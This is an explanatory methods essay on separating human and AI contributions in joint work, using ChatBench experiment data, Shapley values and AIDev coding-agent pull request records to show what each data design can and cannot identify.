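The data come from an experiment in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The experiment randomly assigned each person to a subject, a batch of 12 questions and one of two models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Each person answered three random questions from the batch alone and the other nine while chatting with the model. About half the people, the answer-first group, also tried each of those nine alone before opening the chat. Both models also answered each question 50 times without a human.

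Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = θᵢ − βⱼ

log-odds of a correct answer with model m = κᵢ + αₘ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

- θᵢ is person i's ability when working alone.
- κᵢ is person i's ability when working with an AI.
- αₘ is what model m adds to joint work.
- βⱼ is how hard question j is for someone working alone.
- γⱼ is how much harder or easier question j becomes, relative to other questions, when an AI is available.

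Suppose θ and β are both 0.5, so the person has a 50% chance alone. If κ is 0.8, α is 0.9 and γ is 0.2, the log-odds with the AI are 1.7 − 0.7 = 1, which is a 73% chance.

The level problem remains, because raising every κ by 1 and lowering both models' α by 1 changes no prediction. The solo questions don't prevent this, since they determine only θ, and nothing in the model ties κ to θ. The data determine the sum of κ and α on a given set of questions, and therefore the gain over working alone, but not how that sum divides between the person and the model.

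| Feature of the experiment | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Three solo questions per person | Solo ability, roughly for each person and much better for the whole group |
| Nine joint questions per person | Differences in joint ability between people with the same model |
| The same questions in solo and joint work | How difficulty changes when an AI is available |
| Random assignment of models | The average difference between the two models |
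| Each model run alone | What the AI scores without a human |

### One model per person

Because no one used both GPT-4o and Llama, the contrast between the two models fails the rank test when every person has a separate effect. Random assignment still makes the comparison possible, because two random groups of about 330 people should have nearly the same average ability. Given how much people's joint ability varies, a chance difference between the groups would typically be no more than 1.5 percentage points.

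Random assignment does not show which model suits which person. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people, X and Y, with these joint scores:

| | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | | |
| X | 90% | 60% |
| Y | 70% | 80% |
| **Case 2** | | |
| X | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 70% | 60% |

In both cases, half of the GPT-4o group scores 90% and half 70%, while half of the Llama group scores 80% and half 60%, so the joint results are identical. But half of all people should switch to Llama in case 1, and nobody should in case 2. Asking each person more questions would not help tell the cases apart unless people also tried the other model. Riedl and Weidmann state that they cannot identify this person-by-model term from their data. They could only check whether the gap between the models varied with solo ability, which they measured for everyone, and found that it did not.

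### What the AI adds, and what it scores alone

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised a person's chance of a correct answer by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o raised it by 24, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They estimate that people went from a wrong answer to a right one on 25% of questions with Llama and 29% with GPT-4o, and from a right answer to a wrong one on 12% with Llama and 9% with GPT-4o. Joint work always came after solo work, so practice could have inflated the gains. The extra solo answers from the answer-first group suggest slight fatigue instead, which would make the true gains a little larger than estimated.

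These gains are leave-one-out losses: they measure how much the result drops without the AI, not the AI's share of the result. Shapley values would give shares, and they need only three averages here: the human alone, the AI alone and both together. ChatBench has all three, but the AI's solo score depends heavily on how it has to answer. The letter-only test makes the model reply with just A, B, C or D, while the free-text test lets it reason at length, as it would in a chat, and uses another model to extract its answer.

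| Correct answers, all 396 questions weighted equally | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Human and AI, straight to the chat | 78% | 69% |

With the letter-only score, the human's Shapley value in the GPT-4o column is half of 58 + (78 − 71), or 32.5 points, which is 42% of the joint result. With the free-text score, the value falls to 24.5 points, or 31%, even though the people and their joint answers are the same.

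The choice also affects a headline comparison. Using the 71% figure, Riedl and Weidmann report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Against the free-text score, people with GPT-4o scored about 9 points lower than the model alone, while people with Llama still scored about 5 points higher than Llama alone.

Free text is the fairer comparison for joint work, since people in the experiment chatted with the model rather than making it reply with one letter. Chang and colleagues also found that free-text scores differed from the joint results by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for letter-only scores.

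### Solo ability as an anchor

Riedl and Weidmann estimate a correlation of 0.34 between solo and joint ability (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54). Three solo questions measure a person poorly. The typical standard error of a person's solo ability was 0.91, larger than the standard deviation across people (0.85). The statistical model accounts for this noise, but a subsample with six solo answers per person is a useful check. In that subsample, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Some of the increase may come from the procedure, because people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may stick to it.

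Both figures are well below 1. A model with two abilities also predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. If abilities follow a bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one who does better alone also does better with an AI 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.34 and 72% of the time at 0.64, compared with 50% by chance.

This makes solo runs less useful as anchors, such as H1's in the earlier example of two humans and two AI systems. Even if we knew a person's solo ability exactly, our uncertainty about their joint ability would still be 77% to 94% as large as before. An error in H1's anchor also shifts everyone else's estimates, raising all the human effects and lowering all the AI effects, or the reverse.

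Using many people as anchors averages out individual surprises, but it does not remove a change that affects everybody, such as people checking less carefully when an AI is there.

Differences in solo ability also shrink when people work with an AI. In a further model, Riedl and Weidmann found that an advantage of 1 in solo log-odds shrank to 0.46 with an AI (0.24 to 0.77). People with low solo ability gained the most, partly because those with high solo ability were already near the top score. An employer who wants to know who works best with a particular AI should therefore compare people's joint results with that AI on similar tasks.

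To explain why some people do better with an AI, Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate how much each person's prompts took account of what information the AI had and needed. People with higher ratings got better results with the AI but did not do detectably better alone, a pattern similar to that of the team players in Weidmann and Deming's experiment. The same prompts produced the AI's answers, so the ratings may simply reflect clear writing. Riedl and Weidmann do not claim to have shown a causal effect.

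### How much of the gain is copying?

Riedl and Weidmann call the gains *synergy*, meaning that the human's and the AI's separate contributions cannot explain them. But their measure also counts every question where the person copied the AI's answer. Copying was clearly common. In pilot data from Chang and colleagues, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and 63 of those times the new answer was the AI's.

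Riedl and Weidmann checked in several ways whether copying could explain all of their results. When they adjusted for how often the AI could answer each question alone, the differences in how much people gained shrank by only 27%. This shows that people differ for reasons other than which questions they got. Copying could still be one of those reasons, since some people copy readily and others ignore the AI.

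Riedl and Weidmann next looked at questions that the AI usually got wrong alone. People still improved on these, by 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 1.40 on the other questions. Copying wrong answers could not produce such a gain. However, they classified the questions by the AI's score when it answered with only a letter. On high school math, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time this way and 85% in free text, so in the chat it could often solve questions that they had counted as too hard for it.

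The same problem affects a check on the answer-first group, which looks at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Riedl and Weidmann add the rate at which people kept their own answer when it was right to the rate at which they adopted the AI's answer when that was right. The total would be 1 if people chose without regard to which answer was right. It was 1.47, which suggests that they could often tell.

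But "the AI was wrong" again means that the model usually failed the question when it answered with only a letter. If the AI gave the right answer in every chat and people always copied it, they would be right in all of these cases and the total would be 2, although nobody exercised any judgment. This check also supports a related analysis, which uses the same letter-only scores to split the information about the final answer into parts due to the human, the AI and both together.

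The most convincing check uses free-text scores on questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone. Joint answers beat the more accurate partner by an estimated 4.6 percentage points (0.9 to 8.1). People with high joint ability also beat a higher benchmark by 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5). This benchmark is the success rate if the pair succeeded whenever at least one partner would have succeeded alone. Beating it is evidence of something beyond choosing between two answers, although the lower limit is close to zero. A person can also beat it without adding anything to the solution, by asking the AI again and recognizing the right answer. If the AI has a 30% chance of being right on each of two independent attempts, at least one is right 51% of the time.

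### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged book or beer reviews or solved logic problems from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation but could not reply to the AI.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
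| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Human with AI advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change when the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

People with AI advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone, but they did worse than unaided people on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong. The average gain therefore depends on how often the AI is right. On the logic problems, the gain would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 37% and people still trusted it as much.

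Riedl and Weidmann treat Bansal's data as a control, since their method found no gain on the AI's errors there but did find one in ChatBench. They attribute the difference to conversation. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because "wrong" means different things in the two data sets. Bansal's participants saw an answer that was actually wrong, while ChatBench's participants may have seen a right answer to a question that the model gets wrong under other conditions. The tasks and AI systems also differed.

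The transcripts show that conversation can make the AI's answers better or worse. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right in free text but people working with it got wrong. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. When it had not, the reason was often that people left out information it needed. On questions the model almost always failed alone, it had given the correct answer in 49% of the conversations where the person answered correctly. An answer that a person copies from the AI can therefore depend on that person's prompt, so knowing who stated it first does not settle who deserves credit for it.

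### Coding agents on GitHub

ChatBench has people answer some questions alone and assigns their AI at random. Records of ordinary work rarely include solo work or random assignment. A large public example is AIDev, which collects *pull requests* from the code-sharing site GitHub. These are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers can accept or reject.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) lists 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents produced up to August 1, 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) gives the number of developers per agent for a smaller version of the data. The other columns below cover only projects with more than 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

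| | Developers, all projects | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation | Accepted | Accepted, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 41,619 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 65% | 75% |
| Devin | 2,897 | 36% | 27% | 12% | 49% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,916 | 30% | 42% | 10% | 38% | 54% |
| Cursor | 753 | 42% | 35% | 7% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 585 | 50% | 19% | 14% | 53% | 62% |
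| No agent detected | | 29% | 27% | 8% | 77% | 83% |

The agents rank differently in the last two columns. Copilot has the lowest acceptance rate overall, but about 30% of its pull requests were still undecided. Among decided pull requests, Devin has the lowest rate.

Most of these records pair people with AI agents. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests, in which a single developer did all the human reviewing and fixing in 78.9%. Every agent in the data depends on people to give it tasks and decide whether to accept the results. The records therefore can't show how much of an accepted change is due to the developer and how much to the agent. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) likewise describes such pull requests as collaborations, and notes that the data do not separate how agents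 work from how developers choose, specify and review the tasks.

### Whether anyone switches agents

Comparing two agents requires developers who used both. The developer counts in the table add up to 47,770, but the data contain 47,303 different developers, so at most 467 of them, or about 1%, used more than one agent. The rest each used only one, so the data are almost as nested as ChatBench's, but without ChatBench's random assignment.

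Projects provide a few more links. By the same calculation, at most 676 of the 61,453 projects received pull requests from more than one agent. Among the popular projects, at most 69 of 856 did. That is a larger share, but 69 projects are still few to divide among ten pairs of agents.

Some study designs remove even these links. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows developers from their first recorded use of Claude Code and excludes those who already used a competing agent. The exclusion makes sense for measuring what happens when someone starts using an agent, but the excluded developers are the ones who could link Claude Code to the other agents.

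The developer's effect is also hard to separate from the project's. There are more projects than developers, so many developers probably worked on projects where nobody else used an agent. If such a developer has a high acceptance rate, the cause could be skill, an easy project or a habit of accepting their own changes.

### Who gets which tasks

The agents also receive different work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers hand Copilot an existing GitHub issue, such as a bug report, while developers call Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. This fits Copilot's large share of bug fixes.

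*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that projects accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features. Codex's acceptance rate was 27 points higher than Copilot's, but its extra documentation work would explain only about 2 of those points. The rest could come from the agents, the developers, the projects or differences in difficulty within each type of task. The best agent also varied by task, with Claude Code ahead on features and Cursor on bug fixes, so a single ranking would mislead some users even if every agent had received the same work.

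Some pull requests without a detected agent probably contain AI work, even though they look like the work of a human alone. Li and colleagues recognize Claude Code by a line in the text crediting it as a coauthor, which developers can leave out. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company where only two of five developers included such lines, so its records understate how much the agent did. Pull request data also leaves out failed attempts that developers discard before opening a pull request, which makes local tools such as Cursor and Claude Code look better.

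| Comparison | What AIDev permits |
|---|---|
| The developer's share against the agent's | Not identified |
| Two agents, for the same developer | Only through the 467 or fewer developers who used several |
| Two agents, within the same project | Only through the 676 or fewer projects that had several |
| Two developers with the same agent | Possible within a shared project, if their tasks were similar |
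| Pull requests with and without a detected agent | Possible within the popular projects, as a description of who submitted what |
| Which agent suits which developer | Not identified for developers who used only one |

Agents' work should be compared with human work from the same project. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that agent pull requests were more common in projects that seldom change their test code, so pooling all projects led to a different conclusion about how often agents add tests than comparing pull requests within each project did.

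A company can get much better data from its own developers by assigning agents at random. Suppose 50 developers each do 20 random tasks with one agent and 20 with another, and reviewers who don't know which agent was used accept about 60% of the results. The average difference in acceptance rate between the agents would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the company could choose a default agent with some confidence. For a single developer the standard error would be about 15 points, so the company would need many more tasks to choose an agent for each person.
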